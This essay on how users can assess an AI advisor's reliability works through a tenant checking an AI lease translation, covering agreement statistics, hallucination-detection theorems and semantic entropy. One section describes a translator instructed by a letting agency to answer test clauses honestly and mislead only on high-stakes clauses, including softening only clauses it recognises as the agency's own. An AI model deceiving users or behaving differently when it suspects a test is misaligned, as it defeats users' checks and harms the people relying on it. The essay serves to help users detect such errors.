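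A real advisor's outputs can sometimes show that it is unreliable. If a fuel gauge read "full" and then "empty" a minute later, we would suspect a fault, which is why contradictions are worth looking for. Titelbaum rules out such evidence by supposing that Roxanne's brother drives or refuels the car every day, so that no pattern of readings would look suspicious.

### Does forbidding this lead to scepticism?

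The philosopher Stewart Cohen showed that reliabilism shares this problem with every other theory on which a source can give you knowledge before you know that the source is reliable. In his example, a table looks red. If that is enough for you to know that it is red, you can deduce that it isn't a white table under a red light, even though you haven't checked the lighting. Cohen calls this the problem of "easy knowledge".

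The obvious remedy is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it, but if this applied to every source, including sight and memory, nobody could start learning. Melchior illustrates the problem with thermometers. To learn the temperature from one, you would first need to know that it is reliable, perhaps by checking it against a second. But you would then need a third to check the second, and so on. If you stopped at two, you wouldn't know whether both were wrong by the same amount.

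James Van Cleve concluded that any theory that forbids bootstrapping leads to scepticism, and was prepared to accept bootstrapping instead. Melchior describes the choice as a trilemma. We can accept easy knowledge, accept scepticism, or deny that people always know what follows from things they know.

Some philosophers defend a limited form of bootstrapping. Peter Markie thinks that it provides evidence of reliability, but not evidence that can answer someone who doubts the source. Michael Bergmann accepts it only where nobody doubts the source or ought to. Ernest Sosa holds that we may trust our senses by default but need a reason to trust an instrument such as a gauge, and Barnett favours a similar distinction. Melchior considers such distinctions ad hoc unless a general principle justifies them.

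The tenant doesn't need to settle this debate. On Sosa's or Barnett's view, an AI translator is an outside source, so the tenant needs some reason to trust it. On Markie's or Bergmann's view, bootstrapping can't help someone who is already wondering whether the translator is any good. Only an unrestricted defence of bootstrapping would help the tenant, and that would also let Roxanne certify her gauge. Asking for evidence about one translator doesn't start the regress, because the tenant can gather it with eyesight, memory and common sense, which they aren't questioning.

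People who build AI systems can face the same circularity. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes it for systems that flag misinformation. To know that the flagged items are misinformation, the developers need to know that the selection process is reliable, but to know that the process is reliable, they need to know that the flagged items are misinformation. They therefore need an independent way to establish one or the other.

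### Asking the advisor whether it is reliable

A user can also ask the advisor directly whether it is reliable. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking the man himself. Barnett shows that the answer sometimes provides a little evidence.

He imagines an island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. Carol meets an islander who is equally likely to be either, and asks, "Are you a knight?" A knight will say yes, and a fool will say yes half the time. A yes is therefore twice as likely from a knight, and should make Carol two-thirds confident that she has met one. A no would show that the islander is a fool. Unlike Roxanne's method, this one could have produced evidence against the source, so it is informative.

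If the same islander had instead said that some other islander was a knight, Carol could have been three-quarters confident of that. His claim to be a knight himself is weaker evidence because a fool who is wrong about himself always calls himself a knight, whereas a fool who is wrong about someone else may call a fool a knight or a knight a fool.

Carol's modest gain can disappear if the island also has knaves, who always answer incorrectly. A knave will say that he is a knight. Suppose all three types are equally likely. After a yes, the chances are 40% for a knight, 20% for a fool and 40% for a knave, so the islander's expected reliability is

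0.4 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 50%

It was also 50% before he spoke. Carol now has more reason to think that he is extreme in one direction or the other, but no more reason to believe what he says.

The tenant needs to know how often a bad translator would claim to be good. A translator that has learned only the everyday sense of *grundsätzlich* may have no sign that it is missing the legal sense, and could describe itself as good at legal German as readily as one that knows it. A translator that the letting agency has instructed to soften clauses falsely claims to be good.

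### One advisor and a thousand answers

Statistics has a version of the same problem. Suppose the tenant asks the translator 1,000 yes/no questions about whether various lease clauses are valid, and it answers yes to 600. Let q be the share of yes answers it gives, π the share of questions whose true answer is yes, and a its accuracy, which for simplicity is the same on both kinds of question. It answers yes when it is right about a true yes or wrong about a true no, so

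q = πa + (1 − π)(1 − a)

The tenant knows that q is 0.6, but this one equation has two unknowns. All of these advisors would produce 600 yeses:

| Accuracy (a) | True share of yes (π) | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6 |
| 0% | 40% | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

Many other combinations also fit, with any accuracy from 0% to 40% or from 60% to 100%. The tenant can rule out only an accuracy between 40% and 60%. Asking 100,000 questions would measure q more precisely but wouldn't narrow those ranges much. Sorting the questions by topic doesn't help either, because each new topic adds one equation and one new unknown, the share of its questions whose true answer is yes.

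*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) discusses this problem for people who label medical data. A doctor who marks many scans as positive may be seeing a lot of sick patients or may be too quick to diagnose, and we can't tell which from the doctor's rate of positives.

Outside information can resolve the ambiguity. If the tenant learned from a published survey that 70% of such clauses are valid, they could solve the equation for the advisor's accuracy and get 75%. This method fails if exactly half of the clauses are valid, because an advisor of any accuracy would then answer yes half the time.

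*From Seeing to Reporting (2026)* proves a general result for AI models that list the objects in an image. If two possible worlds produce the same outputs, and a report is accurate enough in one but not the other, no rule that uses only the outputs can tell the two worlds apart. Methods that seem to do so assume that one of the worlds doesn't occur.

### Three advisors with independent errors

Three advisors are enough to estimate accuracy without knowing any correct answers. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety (2025)* traces the idea to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 worked on how to grade doctors without knowing the truth about their cases.

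Suppose the advisors' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Two advisors agree when both are right or both are wrong. If e = 2a − 1, so that e is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection, their agreement rate is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = (1 + e₁e₂)/2

The true share of yes has dropped out. Suppose advisors 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives

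e₁e₂ = 0.48, e₁e₃ = 0.32, e₂e₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the two products that contain e₁ and dividing by the third leaves e₁²:

e₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So e₁ is 0.8, and advisor 1 is right 90% of the time. Then e₂ = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and e₃ = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, which means advisors 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30% with exactly the same agreement rates. The calculation therefore has to assume that the advisors do better than chance. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) assumes only that most of them do. It also allows accuracy to differ between questions whose true answer is yes and those whose true answer is no, and proves that the estimates become more precise as the number of questions grows, which never happens with a single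 advisor.

Two advisors can sometimes be enough. Hanada and Futami use a 1980 result by Hui and Walter about pairs of imperfect medical tests. It applies if the questions fall into two groups with different true shares of yes, each advisor is equally accurate in both groups, the advisors' errors are independent, and both advisors beat chance. The answers then determine each advisor's accuracy and the true share of yes in each group.

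### Why copies break the method

Suppose the tenant asks the same questions in three chats with one translator, and the answers always match. Every agreement rate is 100%, so the formula gives e = 1 and an accuracy of 100% for all three chats, even if the translator is right only 70% of the time.

A single copy also does harm. Take the 90% and 80% advisors from the example, and replace the third with a copy of the 80% one. The two copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the best advisor 74% of the time. The calculation for the best advisor becomes

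e₁² = (0.48 × 0.48) / 1, so e₁ = 0.48 and a₁ = 74%

The method estimates that both copies are 100% accurate and ranks the best advisor last, because it treats the copies' agreement as evidence that they are right. This error can't be detected from the agreement rates, since two perfect advisors and an independent one that is 74% accurate would produce exactly the same rates. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data (2021)* derives the general result that when two sources depend on each other positively, the method overrates them and underrates the source compared with them.

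Language models can make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that one pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)*, a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

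Researchers still use this approach. *A Jury, Not an Electorate (2026)*, for example, estimates the reliability of each model in a group without labels, and proves that the models' answers determine those reliabilities if its assumptions hold. But Gorbett and colleagues point out that estimators assuming independent errors fail when models make the same errors. Checking for shared errors requires evidence other than the models' answers.

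### A theorem about detecting hallucinations

Perhaps a clever enough program could detect errors that the tenant can't. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked when a program can tell whether a language model hallucinates, that is, produces convincing but false statements.

The setup includes a list of possible worlds, which may be infinite, and one of them is the actual world. Each world fixes which statements are true. The detector eventually receives every true statement, one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary. It can look up whether a statement is true in any world on the list, and whether the model would produce it. After each new statement, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on. It has unlimited computing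 power, but nobody tells it whether a guess was right.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for a list of worlds exactly when the actual world can be identified from true statements alone. E. Mark Gold posed this identification problem in the 1960s as learning a language only from correct sentences, as a child largely does. According to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit (2025)*, Gold showed that this is impossible for essentially any interesting collection of languages that includes an infinite one. Dana Angluin later found the exact condition under which it is possible.

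Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the set-up with worlds in which the "true statements" are the multiples of some number. If the truth is the even numbers, a model that produces multiples of 4 makes no errors, but one that produces multiples of 3 does. They say that detection is impossible for this collection of worlds, which appears to be a slip, because the smallest number seen so far will eventually identify the actual world.

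A different collection does show the difficulty. Suppose that only the number 1 is true in world 1, only 1 and 2 are true in world 2, and so on, and that every number is true in one further world. The model produces every number. At first the detector sees only 1, again and again. This might be world 1, so it must eventually report that the model hallucinates. Once it does, it starts seeing 2. This might be world 2, so it must eventually do so again. If this continues forever, the detector sees every number, so this is the world where they are all true. The model never hallucinates in that world, yet the detector has reported infinitely many times that it does. No detector can avoid this, because the true examples seen so far never show whether any larger number is false.

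Labelled errors change the result. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection then works for every countable list of worlds. In their proof, the detector receives every statement, true and false, with a correct label, and accuses the model as soon as it receives a statement labelled false that the model would produce. It never accuses a model that produces no falsehoods, and it eventually accuses any model that does, because every false statement appears sooner or later.

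The impossibility result applies to a detector that must be right for every world on the list and every order of examples, where a single falsehood among infinitely many outputs counts as hallucination. A program that catches most of a model's errors would fail this standard but still be very useful. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether it is easier to detect only that the share of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

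The positive result also has limits. The detector eventually reaches the right answer, but it can't rule out a later error at any stage. The theorem doesn't establish how many labelled errors are enough, or what happens if some labels are wrong. The labels have to come from someone who can already tell true statements from false ones, and the tenant can't do that on most points of German tenancy law. The tenant can label only answers to questions they can already answer, so any test of the translator has to start with those questions.

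## Testing the advisor on questions the user can mark

The tenant already knows their own name, the address of the flat, the rent they agreed and the day they move in. They can ask the translator what the lease says about these, count its mistakes, and assume that it makes mistakes about as often on the clauses they can't mark. Unlike Roxanne's readings of her fuel gauge, this test can reveal the translator's mistakes, because the tenant didn't get the correct answers from the translator.

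### Finding questions to mark

Goldman argues that a novice with no reliable opinions about a subject can still mark some of an expert's answers in it, because anyone can later check some statements that at first only experts could judge. The prediction of the eclipse in Santa Fe is one example. Repairs are similar, since few people know what is wrong with a broken air conditioner, but anyone can tell whether it runs after the repair.

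Goldman adds that a lucky guess is unlikely on many of these questions because they have so many possible answers. A patient who asks a doctor for treatment is in effect asking which of tens of thousands of medicines will help. By contrast, someone guessing on ten yes/no questions will get them all right about once in a thousand attempts. The tenant should therefore ask "How much is the deposit?" rather than "Is the deposit €2,400?", which also gives the answer away.

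Names, sums and dates are the easiest things to mark in a lease, but they look much the same in German and English. If the translator turns "1.200 €" into €1.20, the tenant will notice. If it correctly gives €1,200, the tenant learns that it can handle German number formats, but very little about how well it translates notice periods.

A better test would use whole clauses. If the tenant finds a sample German lease with a professional English translation beside it, they can give the AI translator the German text and compare the two English versions without knowing any German.

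Other answers, such as the landlord's reply when the tenant gives notice, will arrive too late for tomorrow's signing. They could still help with the next lease if the translator is the same system by then. Goldman thinks it is reasonable to trust people trained by experts with a good record. This is less certain for an updated AI model, which may be better on average but still make mistakes that the old one didn't.

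### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose the translator gets all thirty clauses of the sample lease right. If it mistranslates a proportion p of such clauses, and each clause is an independent test, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰. A translator that gets 10% of clauses wrong would therefore have about a 4% chance of making no errors in the sample.

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with n correct answers in a row, set the chance of a clean record to 5%:

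(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Correct answers in a row | 3/n | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the limit. This means that a translator with a higher error rate would have made at least one mistake in the test at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below the limit, because what the tenant should now believe also depends on what they believed before the test.

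Thirty questions are usually enough to expose a bad translator. One that gets 1% of clauses wrong is about 600 times as likely to get all thirty right as one that gets 20% wrong, but only about 3.4 times as likely as one that gets 5% wrong. At a 5% error rate, the tenant should expect two bad clauses in a lease of forty. For a 95% chance that all forty are right, the error rate would have to be below about 0.13%. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take more than 2,300 correct answers in a row.

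The tests must also be independent. A translator that handles only the everyday sense of *grundsätzlich* will tend to fail on every clause that depends on the legal sense, so six such clauses are closer to one test than to six. If the thirty clauses fell into five groups of six, and the translator got each group either all right or all wrong, the tenant would have only five tests. A clean record would then be compatible with an error rate of up to 45%.

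### From marked clauses to unmarked ones

The 3/n limit applies only to the kind of question that the user tested. Suppose the tenant can mark ten of the forty clauses, and that they somehow know that the translator's error rate on clauses of this kind is 1%. If its error rate on the other thirty is u, its error rate on the whole lease is

0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × u

Since the test doesn't measure u, the total could be anywhere from 0.25% to 75.25%. Testing more clauses of the first kind won't narrow this range, so the tenant has to assume something about how the two kinds of clause compare.

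The translator may well make more mistakes on the unmarked clauses. Users can often mark a question because its answer is common knowledge, and common knowledge probably appears often in a model's training data. The sample lease and its translation may also be in the training data, in which case the translator could have memorised the answers. A friend's old lease with an unpublished sworn translation would make a better test.

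AI ability can also vary sharply between tasks that look alike. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found signs of unevenness in the small models they tested, whose errors varied mostly from question to question.

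Gans offers a theory of what this unevenness means for users. He imagines tasks as points along a line. The AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the rest from the nearest known point on each side. If those points are at distances a and b from the task, the expected squared error is

ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two of them, and it grows with the size of the gap.

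He compares this to a bridge on pylons, where long spans sag more than short ones. Suppose the spans are alternately 2 metres and 8 metres long, so that the average span is 5 metres. Someone walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average length of the span under their feet is therefore

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If spans over 6 metres are unsafe, the average span is short enough, but the average weighted by distance walked is too long, because longer spans take up more of the walk. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When known points are scattered completely at random, the gap around a randomly chosen task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

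The tenant's test could mislead even more than the average span suggests, because questions with well-known answers probably lie close to the pylons. In an 8-metre span, the expected squared error in the middle is about twenty times what it is 10 centimetres from a pylon. A user who tests only near the pylons could find no errors even on a bridge with very long spans.

Better models don't necessarily solve this. Doubling the number of pylons would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, making every part of the bridge safer, but the walker would still walk 80% of the distance on the longer spans. But Gans's result depends on new knowledge being spread evenly. If a company found its model's widest gaps and filled those first, the model would become less uneven as well as more accurate. The theory also doesn't measure how uneven any actual model is.

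If users knew which tasks an AI handled reliably, they could use it for those and avoid the rest, and so benefit from an AI that would otherwise be too risky to use. In practice they have to find this out by trying it. Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes abruptly from one task to the next. The tenant has only one evening, so they should choose tests as close to clause 14 as possible. Five notice clauses with known translations would be more useful to them than thirty rent figures.

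### An advisor that waits until the stakes are high

So far we have assumed that the translator is trying to get every clause right. A translator that serves someone else's interests may instead do well on a test to build a reputation. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models the choice of whether to trust an agent whose motives are uncertain. Only the agent's actions can show whether it is reliable, so it benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations, it then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

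Suppose the letting agency controls the translator and could gain €30 by misleading the tenant about a laundry fee, and €2,000 by misleading them about clause 14 (the figures here are invented). The tenant has a 50% chance of noticing a lie about the fee, and would then stop using the translator. Lying about the fee would therefore gain the agency €30 but cost it an expected €1,000 on clause 14, so it does better by translating the laundry clause correctly and lying only about clause 14.

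An honest translator and a dishonest one are equally likely to translate the laundry clause correctly, so a correct translation doesn't help the user judge the translator's motives. A long record of correct translations is evidence that the translator is competent, but a competent translator can also write a more convincing false clause.

People often trust strangers with only small things at first. This limits early losses and exposes impatient cheats. A patient cheat will behave well until something valuable is at stake, which is also when the user most wants to rely on past behavior.

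The test works better if the advisor can't tell which questions are tests. The tenant could take notice clauses whose correct translations they already know and mix them in with the clauses of their own lease. If the agency has instructed the translator to soften every notice clause, some of these will come back wrong. But the test won't detect the softening if the translator softens only clauses it recognises as the agency's own.

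### Cognitive islands

Outsiders can judge an expert by their track record only if they can recognise success. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a domain "obvious" if the average adult can recognise success in it. For example, you can test someone who claims to be an expert axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing at a target. In a "subtle" domain, only people with expertise can tell good work from bad. Many of us couldn't reliably tell a great abstract expressionist painting from a child's.

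We can still assess some subtle domains through their links to obvious ones. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work. Nguyen calls this "indirect calibration", a term taken from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. A cognitive island is a subtle domain with no such links, so only an expert can recognise another expert.

Landlords' replies and court rulings eventually show outsiders what a clause requires, so German tenancy law isn't an island in Nguyen's sense. But they come too late for a tenant who has to sign tomorrow, for whom it is almost an island. Nguyen calls a domain like this, where tests exist but are difficult or obscure, a "cognitive swamp", and gives high-end finance before the mortgage crash as his example.

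Morality is more likely to be a subject in which users can't check the advisor's answers. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague may never find out whether the advice was right, and nor may anyone else. To assess the advice, they have to make the kind of moral judgment they wanted help with. The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that expert moral advice is useless because only people who don't need it can recognise it.

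Nguyen replies that most people are neither complete novices nor perfect experts. He imagines a friend, Samantha, who needs only moments to reach the moral conclusions that take him a month. He has agreed with her often enough to follow her advice in an emergency. Another friend, Jed, has good judgment on the moral questions that Nguyen can assess, so Nguyen also trusts Jed about racial sensitivity, where Nguyen knows his own judgment is poor.

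Nguyen judges Jed on questions he can mark and extends that judgment to questions he can't, as the tenant does. This inference seems reasonable for a person, if someone who is perceptive about most moral questions tends to be perceptive about the rest. It is less secure for an AI whose abilities may have gaps where a person's wouldn't.

Nguyen thinks we can sometimes find an advisor who is better than we are, even though this seems hard to do if we judge advisors by whether they agree with us. For example, an academic advisor may keep raising arguments that the student hadn't thought of but recognises, on reflection, as better than their own. The student can then conclude that the advisor knows more.

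This depends on the student being able to recognise better arguments. People with bad moral judgment are likely to be impressed by bad arguments and choose advisors who make their judgment worse, which affects whom they trust next. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can trap people who are neither lazy nor malicious, simply because they started with the wrong views.

### Marking by agreement

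A user's own beliefs also matter outside cognitive islands. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) says that philosophers who followed Goldman have assumed that novices are competent and unbiased. But real users may mark right answers as wrong. When nobody gives them the correct answers, they still judge their advisor, partly by comparing its answers with their own.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They formed views of an advisor quickly and revised them asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

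Some of that lopsidedness is reasonable. After thirty correct answers in a row, another correct answer lowers the upper 95% limit on the error rate from 9.5% to 9.2%, while a mistake raises it to 14.4%.

How often the advisor agrees with the user can be a useful substitute for marking its answers. If their errors on yes/no questions are independent, a user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. The 20-point gap in accuracy becomes an 8-point gap in agreement. If the user is only guessing, as the tenant would be on most points of German tenancy law, every advisor will agree with them half the time, however accurate it is.

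Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people improve on this by giving more weight to agreement on questions they feel sure about. If the user is right on 95% of those questions, they will agree with one advisor on 77% of them and the other on 59%, which makes the difference between the advisors much easier to notice.

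Researchers tested the idea in three experiments. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which held more. A virtual advisor then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answers. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 70% of the time on their own. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

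In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisors' errors were independent of the participants'. Participants gave higher ratings to advisors who were right 80% of the time than to those who were right 60% of the time, and followed the more accurate advisors more. These effects didn't differ reliably between the group that received feedback and the group that didn't. Within the group without feedback, the better advisors had significantly more influence, but the difference in ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

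The second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. Take ten questions on which the participant gets seven right and three wrong. On average, two of the four advisors behaved like this:

| | Agreed when the participant was right | Agreed when the participant was wrong | Advisor's accuracy | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but often disagreeing | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
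| Inaccurate but often agreeing | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% |

The two advisors differ only when the participant is wrong. The first corrects most of the mistakes, and the second confirms most of them. Without feedback, participants rated advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent, and their ratings didn't reliably distinguish accurate advisors from inaccurate ones. An advisor's accuracy still had a small effect on how much participants changed their answers.

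The same thing could happen with the lease. Suppose the tenant is sure that the German word *Provision* means "provision", when it actually means "commission". A translator that makes the same mistake will seem reliable, and one that correctly writes "commission" will seem to have failed on an easy word.

In the third experiment, all the advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall. When the participant was right, one advisor agreed more often if the participant was also confident, and another agreed more often if the participant was unsure. Without feedback, participants rated the first advisor highest, though its lead over the second wasn't statistically significant. With feedback, they rated the second highest, which gave them more new information.

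Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of people who choose whom to trust in this way. Without feedback, people with the same bias came to trust one another and distrust everyone else, forming clusters that resemble Nguyen's echo chambers.

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found a similar effect with machine advice. Participants used a model's advice to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. The researchers had set the model's predictions in advance.

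The first experiment had 301 participants. They began with twenty cases that people generally felt sure about. Most people were right on fourteen of these and wrong on six. The model matched the majority's prediction on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, depending on the group, but it was right on fourteen in every group. In the 100% group, it made the same six mistakes as the majority. In the 40% group, it was right on those six cases and wrong on six others.

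Participants then moved on to ten harder cases, where the model's predictions were the same for everyone. Those in the 100% group were significantly more likely to follow these predictions than those in the 40% group. Participants thus put more trust in a model that had made the same mistakes as they had than in an equally accurate one that could have corrected them. Greater agreement also made people more likely to accept the model's incorrect predictions.

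In the second experiment, 466 participants learned the model's overall accuracy on the first twenty cases, either 50% or 80%, before they started the harder ones. They got no marks for individual answers, but the overall score was enough for accuracy to have a significant effect on how much they relied on the model. How often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer had a significant effect. In the third experiment, disagreement on cases that people felt sure about reduced their reliance only if they had also felt sure about the cases on which the model agreed with them.

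The effect may also be weaker in other settings. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. They varied the number of hard cases, from one to nine out of ten, on which an algorithm agreed with each person. More agreement barely changed how much people relied on the algorithm.

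That doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier findings. The agreement was on cases that people felt less sure about, where it should count for less, and the researchers had told everyone that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated. But agreement did make participants who got no feedback more confident in their own predictions.

Users can sometimes detect excessive agreement by comparing how often the advisor agrees with them to how often they are right. If a user is right 70% of the time and the advisor agrees 90% of the time, it must be confirming some of the user's mistakes. This comparison requires users to have a realistic idea of their own accuracy. It also helps to get the advisor's answer before revealing their own, since the advisor may simply repeat what they said. If the tenant asks, "*Provision* means provision, doesn't it?", a "yes" is weaker evidence than the answer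 "provision" to "What does *Provision* mean?"

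## Asking the same question again

The tenant can't judge whether the translation of clause 14 is correct, but they can ask for it ten times, in ten new chats, and see whether the answers agree. This takes no knowledge of German. If seven chats give thirty days and three give ninety, at least three of the ten answers are wrong.

### Why the answer can change

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, favoring the more likely ones. Suppose that after the words "The tenant must give", the translator assigns 70% to "thirty" and 30% to "ninety". The answer will then be ninety days in about three chats out of ten, even though the model and the question are the same each time. The rest of the answer will tend to fit whichever number was picked, because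 the model continues from the text it has already written.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely token. Near zero, the translator would answer "thirty" almost every time, and ten identical answers would hide the 30%. People using ordinary chat apps usually can't see or change this setting.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this variation into a test for errors. In their example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D). Such errors depend only on the random draw, so repeating the question can expose them.

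### Measuring the spread

The test has to compare meanings, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. They then calculated the semantic entropy:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

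Here p(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c, and the sum runs over all the meanings that turned up. If the model's probabilities are hidden, the tenant can use the share of answers with each meaning instead, which works about as well and can be calculated by hand. Ten answers of thirty days give an entropy of 0. Seven answers of thirty days and three of ninety days give −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. Ten answers with ten different periods give ln 10, or about 2.3.

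Grouping answers by meaning takes some judgment. In one case, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. The same could happen with "one month" and "thirty days" in answers about a lease.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, meaning that it would be higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 79% of the time. A method in which the model assessed its own answer scored 0.70.

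For longer texts, the researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and then asked GPT-4 those questions. The tenant could do something similar with a page of the lease by asking about the deposit and the notice period separately.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't design the test to detect deliberate errors or errors a model makes consistently, such as common misconceptions learned from its training data.

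### What a stable answer is worth

Suppose the translator gets 20% of clauses wrong. Call an answer stable if all ten chats give the same meaning, and suppose that 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones are stable. These figures are invented, but they show how the test works. Out of 100 clauses, the tenant would get:

| | Right | Wrong | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 72 | 8 | 10% |
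| Unstable answers | 8 | 12 | 60% |

An unstable answer is a strong warning because it raises the chance of an error from 20% to 60%, while a stable answer lowers it to 10%. But eight of the twenty errors are stable, and nothing distinguishes them from the 72 stable answers that are right.

Repeating the question more times catches more of the unstable errors. If the translator gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, three more chats will all repeat it about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), while ten more will all repeat it only 11% of the time. If it gives the wrong answer practically every time, more chats won't help.

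The test can also become less useful as the translator improves. Suppose a new version gets only 10% of clauses wrong, but the errors it no longer makes were all unstable. In every 100 clauses, eight stable errors and two unstable ones remain. If 90% of its right answers are still stable, a stable answer is now wrong 9% of the time, hardly less than before. An unstable answer is wrong only 18% of the time, so most warnings are false alarms, and the test misses 80% of the errors.

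### Errors that come back every time

Something like this seems to happen as models get larger. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted a model's most likely answer as a self-consistent error if it was wrong and fifteen randomly drawn answers from the same model all had the same meaning as it. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

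The researchers then tried several error detectors on four models. Semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 (0.5 is chance) at telling right answers from inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 at telling them from self-consistent errors.

Much of that drop follows from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, and no right answer can have less. If 90% of right answers are stable, as in the invented example, the AUROC would be 0.45, because the only answers that look uncertain are right. Other detectors also got worse, which the definition doesn't explain. One of them, which has the model judge whether its own answer is true, scored 0.67 to 0.85 on inconsistent errors but 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent ones.

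A second model, which the tenant doesn't have, would have caught many of these errors. The larger Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The higher overlap on the HELM questions isn't comparable, because it was measured only on questions that both models got wrong.

Semantic entropy still works to some extent on small open models, with AUROCs of about 0.65 to 0.88 in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). It did much worse on GPT-5.4, for which *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62 on seven sets of questions. Across the models tested in that paper, the repeated answers all had the same meaning for between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced wrong answers, depending on the set.

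Some of this may be because the software grouped answers by the overall similarity of their text, so two amounts that differed by a digit could end up together. When GPT-5.4 read handwritten cheques, standard semantic entropy scored 0.50, but a version that kept track of small differences scored 0.77. A tenant who compares the numbers directly would notice "thirty" changing to "ninety", so they may do better than the software.

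Different answers can also all be right. One question was how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers included 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. If the translator gives two notice periods, the tenant should check whether one applies to the landlord and the other to the tenant.

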